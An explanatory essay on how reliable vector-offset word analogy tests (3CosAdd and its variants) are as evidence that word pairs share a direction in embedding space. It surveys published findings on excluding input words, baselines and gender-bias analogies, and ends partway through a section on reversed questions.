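# How reliable are vector-offset analogy tests as evidence of a shared axis between word pairs?

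## What does a vector-offset analogy test compute, and what is it taken to show?

A vector-offset analogy test examines how a computer model of language represents relations between words. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", the tester takes the vectors (lists of numbers) that stand for the three words, subtracts *man* from *king*, adds *woman*, and checks whether the result is nearest to the vector for *queen*. The test became popular from 2013 as a way to compare methods of producing such vectors. Many readers have since drawn the stronger conclusion that a relation like gender or capital city corresponds to one direction in the model, shared by all the word pairs in that relation. How far a good score supports that conclusion depends on what the arithmetic does.

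### Embeddings, offsets and cosines

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word or token in a model. One can picture it as an arrow from a fixed origin to a point in a space with one dimension per entry, usually a few hundred. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two fast ways to learn these vectors from text, which became widely known through the program word2vec. In one of the two, skip-gram, the program goes through billions of words and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words around it. GloVe, which followed in 2014, fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur near one another.

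With either method, words that turn up in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, give *dog*, *cat* and *cow* as one such group and *emptied*, *carried* and *danced* as another. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths.

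An offset is the difference between the vectors of a pair's two words. For the pair man:woman, it is woman − man, subtracted entry by entry, which gives the step from the point for *man* to the point for *woman*. An offset is itself a vector, so we can use the cosine between two offsets to test whether the step from *man* to *woman* runs parallel to the step from *king* to *queen*.

### The standard test, step by step

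Levy and Goldberg write an analogy question as a:a* :: b:b*, where a:a* is the example pair, b is the query word, and b* is the target, which the tester keeps hidden. In the famous case, the example pair is man:woman, the query word is *king* and the target is *queen*. Real vectors are too long to print, so suppose each word's vector has only two entries, the first for royalty and the second for gender (negative for male, positive for female). Let *man* be (1, −2), *woman* (1, 2), *king* (5, −2) and *queen* (4, 2). These numbers are invented so that the test works.

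1. Subtract *man* from *woman*. The offset is (0, 4).
2. Add the offset to *king*. The result is the point (5, 2).
3. Compute the cosine between that point and every word in the vocabulary. *Queen* gets 0.997, *woman* 0.75, *king* 0.72 and *man* 0.08.
4. Strike out the three words of the question and answer with the highest-scoring word that remains.

No word sits exactly at (5, 2). That is the normal case, as Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, points out, and it is why the method has to look for the nearest word at all. Written as a formula, the procedure is:

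answer = the word x, other than a, a* and b, with the highest cos(x, b + a* − a)

Levy and Goldberg named this 3CosAdd. The answer counts as correct if x is the target. The score doesn't reflect anything else about the geometry, such as how close *queen* is to the computed point or how much closer it is than the next word on the list.

### From demonstration to benchmark

The geometric idea is older than word embeddings. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who in 1973 placed concepts at points in a space with few dimensions and solved problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" by completing a parallelogram. Researchers showed in 2013 that the same construction worked on vectors that a program had learned from running text, without any training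 on analogies.

Mikolov and colleagues called it somewhat surprising that one can compute biggest − big + small, search for the nearest word, and, with well-trained vectors, find *smallest*. They added that large vectors trained on a lot of text could also be used to answer questions about "very subtle semantic relationships", such as that between a city and its country. They then built a test set and used the scores to rank learning methods. With the same training text and vector length, accuracy on the semantic questions was 55% for skip-gram and 9% for an older recurrent network. Their best vectors, with 1,000 dimensions and trained on 6 billion words, reached 65.6% overall. That is a better result than it would be on a school test, because the answer has to be picked from an entire vocabulary and, as Linzen notes, a random guess would almost never be right.

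Their sample answers illustrate what such a score means. Given the pair Einstein:scientist, the method returned *painter* for Picasso and *violinist* for Mozart. Given copper:Cu, it correctly returned *Au* for gold but returned *plutonium* for uranium. Given Microsoft:Ballmer, it returned *Yahoo* for Google. The whole list would score about 60% under the exact-match rule.

Other groups adopted the test, and within three years Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, called it "one of the most popular benchmarks for word embeddings". Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, identify and reject two assumptions behind treating a higher score as better. The first is that words in similar relations should be recoverable from known pairs, and the second is that the 3CosAdd score reflects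 how far a set of vectors encodes linguistic relations. As Linzen describes the intended inference, if the space encodes a relation as a consistent offset, a tester who estimates the offset from one pair, such as *debug*:*debugging*, should be able to use it to get from *scream* to *screaming*.

### The test sets

Most published scores come from three collections of questions, and they differ a good deal in what they cover.

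Mikolov and colleagues built the Google set, which has 19,544 questions in 14 relations. Of the questions, 8,869 are semantic (capitals, currencies, US cities and their states, male and female terms) and 10,675 are syntactic (plurals, comparatives, past tenses and the like). They listed word pairs by hand for each relation and then combined these pairs to form questions, so the large total comes from rather few pairs. The male–female relation has 506 questions by Linzen's count, which is what 23 pairs yield when each serves as the example for the 22 others. The relations also differ greatly in size. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that two of the semantic relations are about countries and capitals and together supply 57% of the semantic questions. An average over the whole set therefore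 depends heavily on capitals.

The MSR set has 8,000 questions and comes from another 2013 paper, by Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig. It tests only grammatical forms of adjectives (good:best :: smart:smartest), nouns (dog:dog's :: cat:cat's) and verbs (work:worked :: accept:accepted), so a high score on it is not evidence about capital-city or gender pairs.

Gladkova and colleagues made BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, to correct this unevenness. It has 40 relations of 50 word pairs each, ten relations in each of four types:

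- inflectional, the grammatical forms of one word (student:students);
- derivational, where a prefix or suffix makes a new word (create:recreate);
- encyclopedic, which takes in facts about the world (Athens:Greece);
- lexicographic, relations of meaning such as synonyms and antonyms (sofa:couch, up:down).

Combining each word pair with the 49 others in its relation gives the 98,000 BATS questions that Rogers and colleagues report, though the original paper gives 99,200. BATS accepts any of several correct answers (both *mammal* and *canine* count as the class a dog belongs to), and its grammatical relations avoid words like *walks*, which can be a noun or a verb. It is still much harder than the Google set. Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS, so a claim that an embedding "solves analogies" is hard to interpret without knowing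 which analogies were tested.

### What people conclude from it

These scores are for embeddings from 2013 to 2016, but researchers still draw the same inference from them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites king − man + woman as revealing a "deeper principle that semantic operations can be performed linearly", then discusses single directions for concepts such as male versus female. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent features as directions, and they think the 2013 finding probably helped make it prominent. They write that such a regularity "would suggest" a gender direction, but they hold that a claim of this kind is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place within the model, the feature and the dataset. Researchers also still run the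 test. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies it to embeddings of whole sentences and to the hidden states of language models, which are the vectors a model computes internally as it processes text.

Liu and colleagues call the success of the arithmetic on word analogies "somewhat fragile", even though their own results favour the parallelogram as an account of which analogies people judge to be good. Finding where the arithmetic might fail requires separating four claims that a single correct answer, such as *queen*, can seem to support.

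The weakest claim is that the method retrieved the right word, which is what the test scores. A correct answer establishes this for that question, vocabulary and set of vectors.

Retrieving the right word does not guarantee that the two offsets are parallel, that is, that *king* differs from *queen* in the same direction as *man* from *woman*. The invented vectors from above show this. If *queen* moves from (4, 2) to (7, −2) and the other words stay where they are, *king* and *queen* have the same gender entry and differ only in royalty. Their offset is then (2, 0), which is perpendicular to the example pair's offset of (0, 4). Yet the cosine between *queen* and the computed point (5, 2) is 0.79, still higher than for any other word in this small vocabulary, including *woman* and *king*, so the test records a correct answer.

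A third claim, that the two classes of word occupy different regions of the space, could by itself explain why offsets are close to parallel. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, give the example of countries and capitals. If text about countries differs from text about cities, the vectors for *France* and *China* may be in one region and those for *Paris* and *Beijing* in another. Every step from a country to a capital then runs in roughly the same direction, including the steps from *France* to *Beijing* and from *China* to *Paris*. That direction carries information about whether a word is a country or a capital, but not about which capital belongs to which country.

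The strongest of the four claims is that correct pairs share a direction that wrong pairs lack. Fournier and colleagues call this pairing consistency, and argue that it is what the analogy test is meant to measure. The natural comparison is with shuffled pairs, which keep the same countries and capitals but match them wrongly. If the vector of each capital were exactly that of its country plus a fixed step d, every correct pair would have the offset d. Matching *France* with *Beijing* would instead give d + (China − France). Since the extra term changes from one mismatch to the next, the shuffled offsets would be less parallel than the true ones. If the two classes of word were merely separated, shuffling should not make the offsets less parallel.

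Even this falls short of an axis if it holds only for the pairs used to find the direction. In a space of 300 dimensions, 50 offsets will ordinarily be linearly independent, and then there is always some direction along which all 50 pairs differ by the same amount, even if the pairs are random words. A fit to known pairs is therefore weak evidence, and the direction also has to hold for pairs that were not used to estimate it. The standard test meets this requirement, because it takes the offset from one pair and the target from another, but it estimates the direction from only one pair. Mikolov and colleagues had already found that averaging ten example offsets raised the accuracy of their best models by about ten percentage points, and Drozd and colleagues later averaged over nearly all the pairs of a relation and tested on the two they had left out. Both still scored the result by whether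 the right word came out nearest, so they improved the estimate of the direction without checking it against wrong pairs.

An axis is one direction along which the members of many pairs differ in the same way, including pairs not used to estimate it. For capitals, this would mean that if we estimate the direction without Canada, the offset from *Canada* to *Ottawa* is closer to it than the offset from *Canada* to *Beijing* is. The same would have to be true of most other countries when each is left out in turn.

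## What happens when the input words are allowed as answers?

In the invented example, *queen* scored higher than *king* even with the input words allowed, so the last step, which excludes them, changed nothing. With real vectors, that step usually determines the answer. Huber (2019) explains in a blog post that the word nearest to king − man + woman in word2vec is *king*, and *queen* comes second. The program prints *queen* because its code removes the input words from the possible answers, a detail that Huber found missing from many courses and tutorials.

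The unrestricted test doesn't exclude the input words, so a, a* and b can be answers like any other word in the vocabulary. Rogers and colleagues call it the "honest" version of 3CosAdd.

### How far the scores fall

Linzen allowed the input words as answers on the Google set, using skip-gram vectors that scored about 60% on the standard test. The nearest word was b in 93% of the questions, a* in 5%, and never a. All other words, including the correct answers, made up the remaining 2% or so. When Rogers and colleagues repeated the test on BATS, b was again the most likely result. In derivational and encyclopedic relations, the result was sometimes a*, in under 30% of cases, and the target was about as rare as a.

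GloVe vectors do somewhat better, but they also lose most of their score. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found that 300-dimensional GloVe fell from 71.85% to 19.42% on the Google set and from 61.64% to 11.85% on the MSR set. When an input word displaced the target on the Google set, it was b 99% of the time. In her tests of 50-, 100- and 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, the best size depended on whether input words were allowed. As the number of dimensions increased, the standard Google score rose from 46% to 63% to 72%, while the unrestricted score rose from 30% to 33% and then fell to 19%.

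Schluter also objects to scaling every vector to length 1 before the test. The 300-dimensional GloVe vectors have a mean length of about 5, and she argues that scaling discards information the learning method was free to use. The length of a candidate word's vector doesn't affect its cosine, but scaling changes the sum b + a* − a, in which longer vectors otherwise count for more. Without scaling, the standard Google score at 300 dimensions fell to 65.32% and the unrestricted score rose to 25.94%, so scaling accounts for only a small part of the gap between the two tests.

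Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, report a similar fall, from 71% to 21%, for the widely used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They also tried 3CosMul, a variant by Levy and Goldberg that multiplies a candidate's cosines with a* and b and divides by its cosine with a. Its score fell less, from 73% to 45%. The perfect similarity of b to itself can outweigh a poor match with a* more easily when the cosines are added than when they are multiplied.

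Rogers and colleagues found that one method, LRCos, performs just as well when the input words are allowed as answers. LRCos, from Drozd and colleagues, trains a classifier on the second words of the known pairs (*sister*, *wife*, *woman*) and then looks for the word most similar to *king* that belongs to the same class. *King* itself should fail the classifier's check, so nobody has to remove it by hand. But LRCos doesn't use offsets, so its success isn't evidence that they are parallel.

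Fournier and colleagues make the widest comparison, scoring six embeddings both ways on BATS. Dict2vec and Numberbatch draw on dictionaries or other external knowledge as well as running text. The BERT and GPT-2 rows use the fixed vectors that these early language models assign to tokens before considering context. Each cell shows percent accuracy on the standard test, then on the unrestricted test.

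| Embedding | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6 → 9.9 | 15.8 → 0.5 | 19.8 (doubtful) → 20.3 | 6.3 → 0.6 |
| GloVe | 64.5 → 22.4 | 16.7 → 2.2 | 28.1 → 12.2 | 8.0 → 0.8 |
| dict2vec | 50.3 → 0.1 | 12.7 → 0.0 | 16.2 → 5.0 | 3.0 → 0.6 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 → 22.6 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 5.6 → 6.6 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| BERT tokens | 56.8 → 1.8 | 28.8 → 22.9 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 1.5 |
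| GPT-2 tokens | 11.9 → 1.9 | 35.9 → 24.8 | 1.4 → 5.0 | 0.3 → 1.1 |

Allowing the input words as answers also changes the ranking of the embeddings. On inflectional relations, word2vec ranks first and Numberbatch fifth of six in the standard test, but Numberbatch ranks first, just ahead of GloVe, when the inputs are allowed. The BERT and GPT-2 vectors keep most of their scores on derivational relations but lose most of their scores on inflectional ones, so the size of the drop depends on the relation as well as the embedding.

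The doubtful entry, 19.8, is probably a misprint. The same row gives .198 as the mean cosine between word2vec's encyclopedic offsets, and that value recurs in another of the paper's tables, so someone seems to have copied it into the wrong column. The small rise from 19.8 to 20.3 doesn't prove this, since three other embeddings also gain on encyclopedic relations, which is possible when the right answer is one of the input words. Still, the word2vec figure for these relations is best left out of any comparison.

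### Why the query word wins

Suppose that every vector has length 1, as in most of these tests. Write o_a for the example pair's offset, a* − a, and o_b for the offset b* − b that would lead from the query word to the target. The computed point is then b + o_a. Since b and b* are equally long, comparing their cosines with this point comes down to comparing dot products, and the target beats the query word if

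(b + o_a) · b* > (b + o_a) · b

Moving everything to the left gives (b + o_a) · o_b > 0. The part b · o_b equals cos(b, b*) − 1, because b · b is 1. The condition is therefore

o_a · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

Fournier and colleagues reach this comparison from a more general expression that also covers vectors of unequal length. In their account the query word wins, roughly, whenever the similarity of the offsets is smaller than the cosine distance between b and b*. The "similarity" in that expression is the dot product, which depends on how long the offsets are as well as on the angle between them. To separate the two, note that the squared length of o_b is 2 − 2cos(b, b*), so the right-hand side is half of that squared length. Fournier and colleagues don't take the next step, but it follows directly if we divide both sides by the two lengths:

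cos(o_a, o_b) > |o_b| / (2|o_a|)

For offsets of equal length, a step from b ends nearer to b* than to b only if the cosine between the offsets exceeds 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. This is because the step has to get more than halfway towards b*, and at 60 degrees it gets exactly halfway.

If the query word b and the target b* have a cosine of 0.6, the dot product of the offsets o_a and o_b must exceed 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for b* to score higher than b. The squared length of o_b is 0.8, so if o_a is equally long, the dot product is 0.8 times the cosine between the offsets. An offset cosine of 0.3 gives 0.24, which leaves b ahead, while 0.6 gives 0.48, which is enough for b* to score higher.

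The target typically scores lower than b, since the average offset cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured in word2vec are below 0.3 for all four types of BATS relation. The standard test can still record a success in these cases. If the target scores higher than every word except b (and possibly a*), excluding those words moves it into first place.

Similar algebra shows when a* ranks above b. With vectors of length 1, a*'s dot product with the computed point minus b's equals cos(a, b) − cos(a, a*). So a* ranks above b whenever the example's first word is more similar to the query word than to its own partner. This would explain why Rogers and colleagues saw a* mainly in derivational and encyclopedic relations. For example, *happy* may well be closer to *sad* than to *happiness*, in which case *happiness* ranks above *sad* for happy:happiness :: sad:?. Such cases should be less common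 in inflectional relations, where the two words of a pair are forms of the same word.

### Are the offsets too short, or do they point in different directions?

Critics of the test disagree about the cause of these failures, but two give similar explanations. Rogers and colleagues infer from their BATS results that adding the offset typically has "a very small effect on the b vector", too small to reach another word. Schluter writes that the two words of a pair are often so close together that they "cancel each other out", which leaves an offset near zero.

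Fournier and colleagues reply that this can't be the reason. If o_b is long enough to lead from b to b*, an example offset of similar length should be long enough too. They find that offsets within a relation do have similar lengths, and that these are comparable to the lengths of the word vectors, so the computed point lies well away from b. In their reading, this point is far from every word in the vocabulary, and b is returned because it is the nearest.

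The 0.5 threshold supports Fournier and colleagues on the main point. Shortening all the offsets in a relation by the same factor doesn't change whether b or b* wins. For example, suppose the query word and target have a cosine of 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the example offset shrinks to match, so that both offsets are half as long. The dot product of the offsets then has to exceed only 0.1, but it has also shrunk to 0.2 times the cosine between them, so that cosine still has to exceed 0.5. When the offsets are about equally long, only the angle between them can explain why b wins so regularly.

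Length does matter when the two offsets differ in length. Suppose the example pair has a cosine of 0.9 and the query pair a cosine of 0.6, which makes o_a half as long as o_b. The cosine between the offsets would then have to exceed 1, so even a perfectly parallel offset would fail to put the target ahead. If the pairs swap roles, a cosine above 0.25 is enough. The target can therefore beat the query word in one question and not in the other, although the angle between the offsets is the same in both. Rogers and colleagues and Schluter could therefore be right about individual questions with an unusually close example pair. Fournier and colleagues rely on average lengths, which don't rule that out. But short offsets are not an adequate general explanation of the 93%.

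### When the exclusion rule forbids the right answer

Excluding the input words can also make a score too low. Rogers and colleagues give the question snow:white :: sugar:?, where the answer is *white* again. Because *white* is an input word, the standard test excludes it, and no embedding could get the question right. If the example pair were blood:red, *white* would be allowed. The problem affects several BATS relations, including country:language, thing:colour, animal:young and animal:shelter.

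When the input words are excluded as answers, a question whose correct answer is one of them can't be answered correctly. In Rogers and colleagues' results, 3CosAdd generally does better the more similar a* and b* are, but accuracy drops again when their cosine reaches 0.9 or more. Rogers and colleagues attribute the drop to questions in which a* and b* are the same word. Nissim and colleagues add cases where both words in a pair are spelled the same, such as *split* and its past tense *split*, or Singapore and its capital. They also point to ordered series, such as silver:gold :: bronze:?, where the answer is *silver*, which is a.

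Allowing the inputs makes these questions answerable, which is probably why some encyclopedic scores in the table go up. But the gain isn't evidence of parallel offsets. In the sugar question, *white* scores higher than *sugar* whenever *snow* is more similar to *sugar* than to *white*, regardless of sugar's colour. The same mechanism would give the right language for two Spanish-speaking countries but the wrong one for Peru and Brazil.

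### The bias analogies

The exclusion rule had its most public consequences in research on gender bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied the Google News vectors, reduced to 26,377 frequent lower-case words and phrases. According to Nissim and colleagues, the analogy in the title came from 3CosAdd. Bolukbasi and colleagues built a different procedure for the systematic part of the study, partly because they knew the query word caused problems. They note in an appendix that the query word is often the closest word to the computed point, so the definition has to exclude it explicitly. Once it is excluded, the answer is often a very similar word, and in most of these cases the method produces two opposing analogies, he:x :: she:y and he:y :: she:x.

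Their own generator starts from the pair she:he alone. It goes through pairs of words x:y and gives each the score

cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

For vectors of length 1, the distance limit allows only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5. Without this limit, the method fails in another way. Given he:she and almost any word x, the best-scoring partner is *her*, because *her* differs from a random word mainly in being more feminine.

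Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 150 best pairs, using each first word x only once, and showed every pair to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least five of the ten judged 72 pairs to be appropriate gender analogies, such as queen–king and sister–brother. At least five also judged 29 pairs to reflect a stereotype, including nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry. These judgments were not entirely unprompted, because the questionnaire printed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* includes "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype.

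This generator compares offsets directly, so a word can't score well just by being close to its own starting point. It also can't return the same word for both genders. The offset from *doctor* to *doctor* is zero and has no direction, so such a pair always scores 0, as Nissim and colleagues point out. The list of 150 could therefore never have included doctor–doctor, however neutral the word was. The same limit applied after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from words that ought to be neutral. For "he is to doctor as she is to X", the original vectors gave *nurse* and the corrected ones gave *physician*. Because *doctor* was barred, a synonym was about as neutral an answer as the search could return.

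Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that the input words could come back, and ran the best-known questions again with 3CosAdd on the Google News vectors:

| Question | Inputs barred | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to X | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to X | homemaker | computer programmer |

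Although *doctor* is a* in the order of these sentences, the sum is doctor − man + woman either way, so the question is the same as man:woman :: doctor:X, with *doctor* as the query word b. This is the familiar result in which the answer is b itself. The table also shows that the standard test gives the classic answer *nurse* with *he* and *she*, but *gynecologist* with *man* and *woman*.

The generator's formula gave unstable answers too. Nissim and colleagues fixed *doctor* in the man–woman question and varied the distance limit. With the 50,000 most frequent words, the answer was *doctors* at a limit of 0.8, *nurse* at 0.9, *midwife* at 1.0 and *woman* at 1.2. With 100,000 words, the answer at all four limits was *gynecologist*, which ranks 51,839th by frequency and so just misses the smaller list.

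The results also depend on how people choose and report the questions. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious bias. Its first version reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but Manzini and colleagues had accidentally run the question the other way round and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". In five of the six examples in the second version, an input word would have ranked above the reported answer if input words had been allowed as answers.

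Nissim and colleagues rightly conclude that it isn't fair to call an embedding biased for failing to return *doctor* when the code forbids it. But the unrestricted answer doesn't show that *doctor* is neutral either. The same test returns *king* for king − man + woman, although *king* is not a gender-neutral word. The test returns the query word unless some other word differs from it in nearly the same way as *woman* differs from *man*, so it could return *doctor* even if the embedding's occupation words had a moderate gender slant. Nissim and colleagues also hold that embeddings contain human biases and that analogies are a poor way to detect them. Bolukbasi and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on the analogy search. They measured how far each occupation word lies towards *she* or *he* along the direction between the two, and the result had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the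 crowd's ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are.

### Don't people rule out the input words too?

The exclusion rule has a reasonable defence. Anyone who understands the question "man is to woman as king is to what?" knows that *king* is not a sensible answer. Nissim and colleagues note that analogies traditionally have four distinct terms and that every question in the original Google set follows this pattern. The rule also removes only three words from the vocabulary, so it barely reduces the number of possible answers.

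Linzen accepts that people would also leave out the input words, but argues that building this rule into the program casts doubt on the score as evidence about the geometry of the space, even though it makes the program better at solving analogies. A person who rejects *king* is using knowledge of how analogies work, whereas the program gets that knowledge from its programmer, not from the vectors. The rule is harmless in an analogy solver unless an input word is the right answer. But in a test of whether the offset from *man* to *woman* leads from *king* to *queen*, it hides the fact that such offsets usually lead to a point nearer to the starting word, here *king*.

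A low unrestricted score is weak evidence against a shared axis, because the test is very strict. Two directions picked at random in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. Offsets with a cosine of 0.3 are therefore far more parallel than chance would make them, but they still fail the test if they are equally long. Fournier and colleagues also argue that offsets too dissimilar to pass the analogy test may still be similar enough to encode a regularity. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) takes their results to show that the regularities are real, but calls the 3CosAdd test "not a useful measure to begin with". Interpreting newer 3CosAdd scores, such as those on BATS in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), still requires knowing whether the input words were allowed as answers.

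## How much of the score comes from the target already lying near the query word?

Even when the input words are excluded, a target that already lies close to the query word has an advantage over the rest of the vocabulary. In Linzen's example, if the nearest neighbour of *scream* is *screaming*, adding a small offset to *scream* in any direction may well give a point closer to *screaming* than to any other permitted word. The test then counts debug:debugging :: scream:? as a success even if the two pairs' offsets point in different directions.

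### The score as a sum of similarities

Levy and Goldberg rewrote the standard test in a form that contains no offset. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine between a candidate x and the computed point is x · (b + a* − a) divided by the length of that point. The length is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the dot product separates into three cosines. The answer is therefore the permitted word x with the highest value of

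cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

For man:woman :: king:?, the test selects a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*. This is the same calculation as in the parallelogram picture, but describing it this way makes it easier to see that one large term can outweigh the other two.

Levy and Goldberg's example is London:England :: Baghdad:?. The target is *Iraq*, but their skip-gram vectors gave *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city:

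| Candidate x | cos(x, Baghdad) | cos(x, London) | cos(x, England) | Sum as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.755 | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.748 |
| Iraq | 0.631 | 0.130 | 0.153 | 0.655 |

*Iraq*, the correct answer, is more similar to *England* than to *London* by 0.023, while *Mosul* is less similar to *England* than to *London* by 0.011, so the offset gives *Iraq* an advantage of 0.034. But *Mosul* is 0.124 closer to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is, so *Mosul* wins. Both candidates are so dissimilar to *England* and *London* that those two comparisons can hardly change the result.

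Levy and Goldberg proposed 3CosMul to deal with such cases:

answer = the permitted word x with the highest cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. Multiplying compares words by proportional rather than absolute differences in cosine. *Mosul* has a 20% higher cosine with *Baghdad* than *Iraq* does, but *Iraq* has an 18% higher cosine with *England* and an 8% lower one with *London*, so *Iraq* scores 0.736 and *Mosul* 0.691. Across the full test sets, 3CosMul raised accuracy with the same vectors from 62.7% to 66.7% on the Google questions and from 54.0% to 59.1% on the MSR questions.

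But the Baghdad example makes the remedy look better than it is. Levy and Goldberg say that for embeddings, whose cosines can be negative, they first convert each cosine to (cos + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. The scores of 0.736 and 0.691 match the unconverted cosines. After conversion, *Mosul* gets about 0.87 and *Iraq* about 0.83, so *Mosul* again ranks higher.

### What decides between the target and a rival word

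Fournier and colleagues split the target's score in a different way, which gives the similarity of the offsets a term of its own. Because b* = b + o_b,

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

The term b · b* reflects the similarity within a pair, such as *Baghdad* and *Iraq*, and o_a · o_b reflects how well the two offsets agree. The last term, o_a · b, reflects how similar the example offset is to the query word and doesn't depend on the target. Fournier and colleagues averaged each term over the questions in each of the 40 BATS relations, using the Google News word2vec vectors. Within-pair similarity was the largest term. The offset-agreement term, o_a · o_b, was always positive but almost always smaller.

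A large term doesn't necessarily decide the answer, because the test only ranks words. If every candidate were equally similar to b, closeness to b would add the same amount to every score, and the offset would determine the order. It is more informative to compare the target with one rival word, c. With vectors of length 1, b* ranks above c if

(b · b* − b · c) + o_a · (b* − c) > 0

The first part is the target's head start, which is how much closer it is to the query word than the rival is. The second part is the example offset's contribution. For *Iraq* against *Mosul*, the head start is −0.124 and the offset contributes 0.034, so *Mosul* scores higher.

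If the target b* is the nearest neighbour of b, its head start is positive against every permitted rival. It then wins even without the offset, and still wins when the offset points more towards a rival, as long as that difference is smaller than the head start. Suppose the target has a cosine of 0.7 with b and the closest rival has a cosine of 0.6. If the offset has a dot product of 0.02 with the target and 0.08 with the rival, the target still wins by 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, and the test counts the answer as correct.

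Excluding the query word b from the possible answers makes this problem worse. Because b is closest to itself, the target could outrank it only with help from the offset. With b excluded, a target that already lies near b can rank first even if the offset doesn't help.

Many of the test's wrong answers are also words close to b. In Levy and Goldberg's results for verbs, the right verb in the wrong form was over ten times more common than the wrong verb in the right form. Drozd and colleagues sorted the wrong answers for four BATS relations by hand, using vectors made by compressing word counts. For student:class :: bird:?, where the target is *flock*, 3CosAdd tended to answer *birds*. For questions about the occupations of famous people, only 11% of the answers matched the target, and about 62% were words related in meaning to an input word, typically another person with the same occupation.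 In these vectors, the nearest neighbours of *Bach* are *Haydn* and *Schubert*, which are closer to it than *composer* is.

### Linzen's baselines

Linzen ran three simpler methods on the Google set to measure how well one can score without the offset. All three exclude the input words.

- "b alone" returns the nearest neighbour of b, so the example pair plays no part.
- "Ignoring a" returns the word with the highest cosine to a* + b.
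- "Opposite direction" returns the word nearest to b − (a* − a), so it subtracts the offset that 3CosAdd would add.

Linzen tried the baselines on skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. With a context window of five words on either side, using only the query word, b, gave the correct answer to 70% of the plural questions, and even reversing the offset gave the correct answer to 45%. Rogers and colleagues report that using the offset properly scored only about ten percentage points higher than using b alone. Linzen concludes that these questions may test whether a plural is close to its singular rather than whether the vectors represent the plural as an offset. The baselines did poorly, however, on superlatives such as bad:worst.

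Searching for a word close to both a* and b, ignoring a, did better than searching near b alone in ten of the 14 relations. Adding a* gives the search an example of the kind of word it should find. For Athens:Greece :: Baghdad:?, a word similar to both *Greece* and *Baghdad* is likely to be *Iraq*. This search uses no offset, because it never subtracts a.

Linzen compared three sets of vectors that differed only in their context windows. The margins are in percentage points:

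| Context window (words on either side) | 3CosAdd accuracy | Margin over ignoring a | Margin over b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 41 | 42 |
| 5 | 60% | 29 | 36 |
| 10 | 58% | 26 | 33 |

Subtracting the last column from the accuracy shows that searching with b alone gets the right answer to 11%, 24% and 25% of the questions. That is about a fifth of the 3CosAdd score with the smallest window and about two fifths with the others. If the search also uses a*, the five-word vectors reach 31%, or about half the 3CosAdd score.

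These fractions only roughly measure how much of the score comes from closeness. Some questions answered correctly using b alone may also have parallel offsets, in which case the target would have ranked first either way. In other questions, the target may be the second-nearest word to b and need only a small shift to rank first. The baseline gets these questions wrong, even though the target ranks first in the full test mainly because it is close to b.

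The two-word window has the lowest accuracy but the largest margins, so Linzen counts it as the strongest evidence for consistent offsets. Accuracy also varies by relation in ways the averages don't show. On verb pairs such as decrease:decreases, the two-word window reached 70% and the ten-word window 44%, but on US cities and their states, the two-word window reached only 42% and the ten-word window 68%. For nationalities and common capitals, the accuracies were similar, but ignoring *a* accounted for much more of the score with the ten-word window.

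Linzen recommends that every study using the test report the score for b alone, and possibly the score for ignoring a. The newer paper *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* excludes the three input words and counts only the top answer, so its BATS scores would also need these baselines before they could count as evidence about offsets.

### Reversing the question

As another check, Linzen swapped the words within each pair, so that debug:debugging :: scream:? became debugging:debug :: screaming:?. This reverses both offsets but leaves the angle between them unchanged. If the test measured only how parallel the offsets are, accuracy should stay the same.

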